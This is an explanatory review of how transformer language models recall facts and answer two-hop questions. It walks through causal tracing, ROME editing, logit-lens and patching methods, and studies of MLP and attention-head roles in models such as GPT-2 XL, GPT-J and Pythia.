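# How Language Models Recall Facts and Chain Two of Them: Circuit Accounts Before and After Attribution Graphs

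## Facts, two-hop questions and the parts of a transformer

Large language models are programs that continue text, and much of what they produce is factual. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "Austin". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas. A person would work out the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model also takes those two steps internally or goes straight from Dallas to Austin, perhaps because it memorised a similar sentence in training.

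The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal numbers to try to work out how it computes its output. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that the question also matters in practice. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer corrected that one fact inside a model. If the model works out the Dallas answer from its parts, it should now answer "Houston", but if it recalls that answer as a single stored fact, it will still answer "Austin".

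### Triples and composition

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, for example (Texas, capital, Austin). One can also treat the relation as a function that takes the subject and returns the attribute: capital(Texas) = Austin. This only works where there is a single answer, or at least one that is much better known than the rest, so Yang and colleagues restrict themselves to facts of that kind. A two-hop query feeds the result of one function into another:

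r2(r1(e0)) = e2

In the Dallas prompt e0 is Dallas, r1 is "state containing", r2 is "capital" and e2 is Austin. The value in the middle, e1 = r1(e0), is Texas. It is the bridge entity: the attribute of the first fact and the subject of the second. (Numbering varies between papers. Yang and colleagues count entities from 1, so their version reads r2(r1(e1)) = e3.)

The formula specifies the right answer but not how a network arrives at it. A model can write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers (chain of thought) or do this step internally (latent reasoning). It can also take a shortcut, a route from e0 to e2 that never passes through e1. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, screened for shortcuts by deleting parts of the query. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model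 also answers "Yoko Ono" to the nonsensical "The spouse of Imagine is", the song alone is probably enough to produce her name. For the Dallas question, the equivalent prompt would be "the capital of Dallas is". Passing such a screen doesn't prove that a model reasons in two steps, since it might have stored "capital of the state containing" as a single relation.

### From tokens to logits

These models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word and the colon count as one token, the Dallas prompt has ten, with "Dallas" ninth and "is" tenth. A single word can also take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Llama 3.1 needs four for "Colosseum".

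The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. No layer replaces the vector it receives. It adds to it, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token position i at layer ℓ as

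x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m that of its MLP layer. The running sum at one position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. Because the layers only add, whatever layer 5 writes is still there for layer 30 to read, unless something in between cancels it.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common interpretation is that the layer works like a lookup table, where the first matrix detects patterns in the vector and the second adds content associated with each detected pattern. For example, an MLP layer at the ninth position could detect "Dallas" and add something that stands for "Texas".

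Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it may read from, then copies over a weighted mixture of their information. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" comes fourth, before the city, so the hidden states at "capital" are identical whether the sentence goes on to Dallas or to Oakland. Anything that depends on Dallas has to arise at the ninth position, where "Dallas" appears, or at the tenth. At the ninth, the model can also use information from "capital" and "state containing".

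After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the model outputs "Austin" if that token has the highest probability. For a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the prompt and runs again.

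### Why the order of layers matters

Within one forward pass, each layer runs once, in a fixed order and with its own weights. If a 40-layer model stores (Texas, capital, Austin) in the MLP layers between 5 and 15, but "Texas" only appears in the residual stream at layer 20, those layers have already run and the lookup can't happen. The model then needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer, or some other route to the answer. Chain of thought avoids this problem because once the model has written "Texas", the word becomes an input token and enters at the first layer.

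Biran and colleagues found signs of this constraint in six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 on average and the final answer around layer 17, on queries that the model got right. They then took queries where a model answered each single-fact question correctly but failed the combined one, and copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, so that the early layers processed it a second time. In 32% to 66% of these failures, depending on the model and the position, at least one such "back-patch" produced the right answer.

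That fits the explanation that the first fact arrives too late. However, the criterion for repair is lenient, because a query counts as repaired if any one pair of source and target layers works, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs. The percentages measure how often a repair exists, but they don't establish that lateness caused each failure.

The order doesn't always hold in longer chains either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied queries of up to four hops. On four-hop queries in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at 5.6. They saw no such inversion on two-hop queries, so the order still holds for prompts like the Dallas one.

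### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

All of these findings rest on a few techniques. Some only read a hidden state, and others change it and record the effect on the output.

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a hidden state. It applies the unembedding step, which normally runs only after the last layer, to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, producing a ranking of vocabulary tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, applying the lens to the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The method needs no training and little compute, but it works poorly in early layers and can only identify single tokens.

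*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to translate hidden states into text. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run into a run on a different prompt, designed to draw out a description. One such prompt lists a few names, each with a short definition (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung), and ends in a placeholder, whose hidden state the researcher overwrites. The model then continues with a name and a definition for whatever the inserted vector encodes. This works in early layers where the logit lens mostly fails. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the layers that run after the insertion can add information. This is a concern for two-hop questions, because a vector that encodes only Dallas might well yield a description that includes "Texas".

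Activation patching replaces hidden states in a model to test which ones affect its output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the second, overwrites one hidden state with the corresponding saved one, and measures how much the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. This is repeated for each layer and position. For the Dallas prompt, the natural second prompt is the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". If patching in a hidden state from the Oakland run changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The information could be "California", but it could also be just "Oakland",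 with later layers getting from Oakland to Sacramento.

The direction of the swap also matters. Copying a hidden state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the state is necessary. The two tests can give different results, particularly on prompts like the Dallas one. If the model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct route, disrupting either route may barely change the output, and a researcher who ran only the second test could conclude that neither route does anything. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of backup heads, which take over part of a job when another head fails. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

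Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it, by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many texts. A version for attention, called attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers. Zeroing a hidden state removes more than the information under study, because the vector at "Dallas" also encodes, for instance, that the text is in English and that it states a fact.

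Steering strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the patterns they had identified with Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This tests the intermediate step more directly than swapping cities does, because the prompt still contains "Dallas" and only that step changes. The test depends on the researchers having labelled the patterns correctly.

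### Decodable information and used information

If a logit lens shows "Texas" at the ninth position, "Texas" can be decoded from the hidden state there, but the model may not use it to reach "Austin". A supplementary example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows the difference with a small network that takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second value reaches the output. Someone who finds i + j in the first value might wrongly conclude that the network adds i and j first and then adds k. Similarly, a hidden state could contain "Texas" while the model gets "Austin" from somewhere else.

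Real networks show the same gap. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties from the last hidden states of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then deleted that information from the hidden states until no linear probe could do better than guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% in one case and 94.3% in the other.

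Deleting detailed part-of-speech information, which probes could also read, cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing equally many random directions lowered it to 56.5%, so a bit under half of the drop came from the number of directions removed, but the rest is still large. The prediction therefore relied far more on part of speech than on phrase boundaries, although both were easy to decode. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the phrase-boundary information did lower accuracy, by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points.

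A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the hidden states at the objects' positions flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states at those positions, but patching them no longer changed the prediction. Failing to find "Texas" with a reading tool is therefore weak evidence that no Texas step exists. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of probing to 2016 to 2019 and still see a need for care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. A claim that a model goes through Texas needs evidence from an intervention.

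### Two accounts

In the older account, which Geva and colleagues worked out for single facts in 2023, MLP layers gather information about the subject at its last token, and attention heads then extract the requested attribute. The newer account comes from attribution graphs, which trace how individual internal patterns in one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas prompt contains both a Texas step and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Biran and colleagues started from the obvious guess that a model answers a two-hop question by running the single-fact mechanism twice.

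## How MLP layers gather information about the subject

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups found evidence that much of this recall happens in the MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of them tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) or GPT-J (6 billion). Work on newer models has confirmed some of the findings and complicated others.

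### MLP layers as key-value memories

About two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters sit in its MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out the lookup-table reading of these layers in detail, treating each one as a set of key-value pairs. Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output for an input vector x is

MLP(x) = Σⱼ f(x · kⱼ) vⱼ

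Each j stands for one neuron. Its key kⱼ comes from the layer's first matrix, and the dot product x · kⱼ measures how well the input matches that key. The function f (for example ReLU) keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron multiplies the result by its value vⱼ, a fixed vector from the second matrix, and adds this to the layer's output. If the score is 3, the neuron adds three times vⱼ, and if it is −2, the neuron adds nothing.

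To find out whether real neurons look like this, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 text fragments in the training data that best matched its key and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the fragments. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. One neuron in layer 1, for instance, responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more of the patterns concerned meaning, such as a neuron in layer 16 that responded to text about TV shows.

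The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, much as the logit lens does with hidden states, and checked whether the top token matched the actual next word in the neuron's best-matching fragment. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the vast majority of neurons still had no match. Early values may store something useful that this ranking doesn't capture.

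This model's layers also differed from a lookup table in that they combined many entries instead of returning a single match. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, so at least several hundred. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's combined output favoured a token that none of its neurons favoured individually. Even so, the key-value reading has stayed in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, a newer method that learns a separate set of readable features, and finds the key-value memories nearly as easy to interpret.

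Dai and colleagues searched BERT-type models for "knowledge neurons", single neurons that matter for single facts. Their method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up how strongly the correct answer's score responds at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly on several phrasings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons weakened the fact in the model's output, and amplifying them strengthened it. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues later applied the idea to reasoning tasks and found that models sometimes take shortcuts instead of recalling the facts they need.

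### Causal tracing

A neuron can respond to a pattern without playing any part in factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore looked for the hidden states that GPT-style models rely on when they recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all hidden states.
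2. Run it again, but add noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the hidden state at one position and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that it brings back:

IE = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

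*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where adding noise to the subject lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Restoring a state with an indirect effect near 92 percentage points would then bring the probability almost all the way back, even though the run still starts from the noisy subject.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect was a new discovery. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

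A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have written, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored a clean hidden state but kept the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The middle MLP layers therefore appear to turn a state that identifies the subject into one that contains the information needed for the answer.

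This evidence narrows recall to a range of layers but not to a single layer, because researchers who trace MLP outputs usually restore several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten. The layer where restoration has the largest effect also varies a lot between facts. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, the effect for many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range the averages would suggest.

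### The ROME edit

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that identifies the subject and adds some of the subject's memorised properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, changing one layer should be enough to insert a new fact. Their method for doing this is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

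ROME changes only the layer's second matrix, W. Here the key k is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, and not the input pattern of one neuron. The value is the layer's entire output, v = Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first needs a key k\* for the subject. It averages the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token, with a penalty if it changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

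Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix C summarises which keys occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the change to the layer's other stored associations.

On a set of 10,000 question-answering records, GPT-2 XL produced the desired answer 22.2% of the time before ROME's edits and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's score alone is weak evidence that it had found the right mechanism. Harder tests check whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues reported that ROME did both on a set of false statements, whereas competing methods fell short on one or the other.

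### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

If ROME works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on their 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible.

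Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers are better for editing than others, but the better layers are the same for nearly every fact, regardless of where tracing locates it.

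ROME's high scores probably don't fully explain the lack of correlation. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which could have left too little variation for a correlation to appear. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and amplifying one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the remaining 41.5%. The clearest positive relationship came from a task that resembles tracing, where the edit has to force the correct answer out of a noisy subject, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

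These results undermine one argument for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, that a successful edit at a layer shows that the layer stored the fact. The edit may instead override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture. ROME's mathematics also isn't specific to MLP layers, since any matrix can serve as a key-value store. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Overriding a fact in one place may not affect every computation that uses it, including the second step of a two-hop question.

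However, the results don't refute causal tracing. Tracing measures which hidden states carry information about the answer during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights works best. Hase and colleagues say that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. They add that ROME works better on average at that token than at others, although they would want a fact-by-fact analysis to support this.

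### What builds up at the subject's last token

The mismatch between tracing and editing led Geva and colleagues (2023) to ask how a model retrieves a fact during inference. Causal tracing had identified an important position but not what the hidden states there contain. The researchers studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly.

The logit lens, applied at the subject's last token, shows which tokens the hidden state ranks highest. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's highest-ranked tokens at layer 22 included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". The hidden state seems to contain many attributes of the subject, although completing the prompt requires only one. This build-up of attributes is called subject enrichment.

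To quantify it, they defined the attributes rate. For each subject s they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about it, split them into tokens, and removed common words and word fragments. The remaining tokens form a set A(s) of likely attributes. The attributes rate of a hidden state is the share of its 50 top-ranked tokens that belong to this set:

attributes rate = |top 50 tokens ∩ A(s)| / 50

At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was far higher there than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject, or the end of the prompt. This makes sense for names of several tokens, such as "Pietro Mennea", which GPT-2 splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Of these four positions, only the last can receive information from all the others.

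Some of the information is present before the first layer, because the input vector for a distinctive token can already point to related words. The average rate at this stage was 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J for each subject's highest-scoring token, but only 4.1% and 11.5% when the vectors of all the subject's tokens were averaged. The layers must therefore add most of what appears later.

Geva and colleagues tested which components add information about the subject by setting either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive layers. They then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. In these experiments, much of the enrichment happened in layers earlier than the middle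 ones identified by causal tracing, and it was spread over many of them.

The attributes rate is a rough measure because it counts words that tend to appear near the subject, not facts that the model could state. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so part of the rise in the rate could come from the measure becoming more accurate. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole trend. This problem matters less for the removal experiment, which compares hidden states at the same layer with and without the early outputs. However, zeroing ten MLP layers may remove much more than facts.

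Some evidence also suggests that the model uses the enriched state. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's hidden states from early layers, before most of the enrichment, the rate at which attention extracted the correct attribute fell by up to 50%.

### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how the MLP layers get from a name to one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia 2.8B, an open model, gave more than 50% probability to the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football). Names are a good test because one token is usually not enough to identify the person. For example, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this that someone called Michael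 Duncan did too.

The Google DeepMind team located the main stages. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can predict the sport, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. In later layers, a few attention heads pass the sport on to the end of the prompt.

If this account is right, the lookup needs neither the text before the name nor attention from layer 2 onwards. To test this, the team deleted that text and replaced those attention outputs with their averages, so that only MLP layers could do the lookup. The classifier still identified the sport in 85% of cases at layer 6, and in up to 94% when they kept more MLP layers. So the model looks up an athlete's sport largely regardless of whether the context requires it, which fits the finding that the subject's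 hidden state accumulates many attributes. However, the selected athletes may include some whose sport the model predicted correctly without having stored the fact.

The next step was to explain what the neurons in those five layers do. The simplest idea the Google DeepMind team considered was that individual neurons recognise full names. A neuron that computes ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) is active only if both parts are present, and its value could then add everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. Three tests went against this:

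- The neurons should work independently of each other, but cutting the connections between MLP layers lowered performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. For nine facts about Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers are years.
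- The neurons that supply the later attention heads should combine the two names themselves, but earlier layers had already done most of that.

The last test uses a quantity called the non-linear excess. If E is a neuron's average activation, then

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither name)

The excess is zero if the neuron just adds up separate responses to the two names, and positive if it responds specifically to the combination. For the median neuron, its own nonlinear function created only about 23% of the total excess. The rest was already present in the neuron's input.

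They also considered a two-stage process they called "hash and lookup". Early layers would scramble each name into a vector almost unrelated to that of any other name, and later layers would map these vectors to sports. Scrambling would help because a neuron that just adds up its responses to the first name and the surname can't fire for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also firing for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The MLP layers do break up this additive structure, typically getting 60% to 70% of the way to removing it.

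But the sport became readable fairly gradually, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure scrambling would have kept it unreadable until the lookup began. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for other combinations of the same names, so they must already contain some information about which athletes exist. A looser version, in which early layers both scramble names and store some facts, fits the data, but the team found it very hard to think of a result that would rule it out.

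One neuron in layer 5 did have a fairly clear role. Its activation was higher for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". A study that looks only at a neuron's strongest matches, as the 2020 study of keys did, can easily miss this kind of unrelated response.

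The team considers the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure. They attribute this to memorised facts following no general rule. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help with George Brett, who played baseball, so nothing in training favours intermediate steps that a researcher could recognise. This is plausible, but 1,500 facts are also few for a study of five layers with roughly 10,000 neurons each. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) instead constructs MLPs that store a given set of facts, but it still describes the mechanisms of fact storage in language models as unclear.

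### Newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, the broadest check on newer models, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated versions of the tracing and removal experiments on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, tracing again pointed mainly to early MLP layers at the subject's last token. In the Qwen family, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects. The GPT and LLaMA result resembles a finding in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which studied a toy model with two layers and found higher tracing scores for the first MLP layer than for the second.

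Choe and colleagues then restored the subject's hidden state but kept the most influential attention or MLP layers at their noisy values. The indirect effect fell by the following amounts:

| Model | Attention layers kept noisy | MLP layers kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

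By this test, MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. But when the researchers instead set the outputs to zero and used a measure close to the attributes rate, removing early attention in the Qwen-based models caused a large drop. They trust this result more because information can bypass an attention layer that is only kept noisy. They conclude that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

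The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. In Pythia, early attention heads combine the parts of a name before any lookup. If Qwen models do the same, removing early attention would disrupt recall even if the MLP layers held every fact. Choe and colleagues themselves list how models split subjects into tokens as one possible explanation. The differences don't follow model families neatly either, since LLaMA 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in the removal test and a 7B DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

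The account of recall has also become more complicated for single facts in general. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct attribute.

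## How attention selects the attribute asked for

After enrichment, the hidden state at the subject's last token encodes many attributes. The model must output only the one requested in the prompt, and it does so at the final position, so attention heads must carry the information there. Geva and colleagues (2023) concluded that heads extract the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state. The additive mechanisms that Chughtai and colleagues found are less selective, because each can raise the scores of wrong answers as well as the right one. The difference matters for two-hop questions because adding up partial evidence might produce "Austin" without a Texas step.

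### Blocking attention to the subject or the relation

Attention knockout tests which positions the final position needs to read. A head computes its attention weights by applying a softmax to the positions' scores. To block a connection, the researcher sets that position's score to −∞, which makes its weight zero, and the softmax distributes the attention over the remaining positions.

Geva and colleagues took prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple") and stopped the final position from attending to either the subject's tokens or the other earlier tokens, which express the relation. They blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information that can't reach the final position in one layer may reach it in the next. But blocking attention can't undo a transfer that happened in an earlier layer.

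Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation first and information about the subject later. Most of the subject information came from the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually stayed the same when only that token was readable, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when only an earlier token of the name was readable.

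These percentages are somewhat inflated because the first token of a prompt always belongs to either the subject or the relation, and blocking it hurts a GPT-type model's predictions whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. Both peaks remained and came in the same order.

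### Extraction events

Knockout shows where information crosses but not what it contains. Geva and colleagues suspected that what arrives from the subject is the attribute itself. To check, they took the combined output of a layer's attention heads at the final position N, applied the unembedding E to it, and looked at the highest-ranked token. If this is the token that the model goes on to predict, they count an extraction event:

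argmax(E · a(N, ℓ)) = the model's predicted token

The extraction rate is the share of prompts with at least one such event in any layer. The same rate was computed for MLP outputs.

| What writes to the final position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, everything but the subject blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
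| MLP layers | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention is the main route by this measure, and it depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. The heads also select attributes that do not rank highest at the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state and, by definition, first in the attention output. Some of this jump may reflect only a change of format, because the unembedding can miss information that a hidden state encodes differently from the final output.

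Geva and colleagues then asked whether the heads themselves store facts. Besides deciding where to read, each head transforms what it copies, and it does so with a fixed matrix W_VO. Multiplying this matrix by the token vectors on both sides gives a table with one row per vocabulary token, which shows what the head promotes when it reads that token:

G = Eᵀ · W_VO · E

In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head had the attribute among its top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. For example, one head in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple".

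This complicates the idea that MLP layers hold all the facts, but some of the mappings aren't facts about the subject. For Philippus van Limborch, the match comes from a head that links "van" to "Amsterdam", "Dutch" and "Holland". Amsterdam would be a good guess for many people with Dutch names. The table is also an approximation, because real heads read enriched hidden states, not bare token vectors.

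It's unclear how well the extraction rates carry over to newer models, because Choe and colleagues focused on the subject's last token rather than on what attention writes at the end of the prompt.

The definition of an extraction event also excludes any attention output that doesn't rank the answer first, even if it helps the model produce the answer. In nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no layer's attention output ranked the answer first, although the model answered all of them correctly. When an output does rank the answer first, one head may have picked it out, or several heads' outputs may have added up to it.

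### Adding up several sets of answers

Chughtai and colleagues looked at heads individually. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering ten relations, and studied them mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They used direct logit attribution, which applies the unembedding to a single component's output to measure how much that component adds to each token's logit. This works because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, apart from a normalisation step.

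They took this one step further. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so each position k makes its own contribution:

contribution of position k = (weight on k) × (hidden state at k) · W_V · W_O · W_U

Here W_V and W_O are the two factors of W_VO, and W_U is the unembedding. Splitting a head's output by source token shows how much of its support for "basketball" comes from reading "Michael Jordan" and how much from reading "plays the sport of". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar split.

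Chughtai and colleagues sorted heads by comparing how much the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens contribute to the correct answer, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's. The reverse holds for a relation head, and all other heads are mixed. The researchers acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

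Subject heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of some of its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Head 17 in layer 22 raises "basketball" for basketball players, and the model extracts "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. Another subject head, in layer 17, raises geographical attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal.

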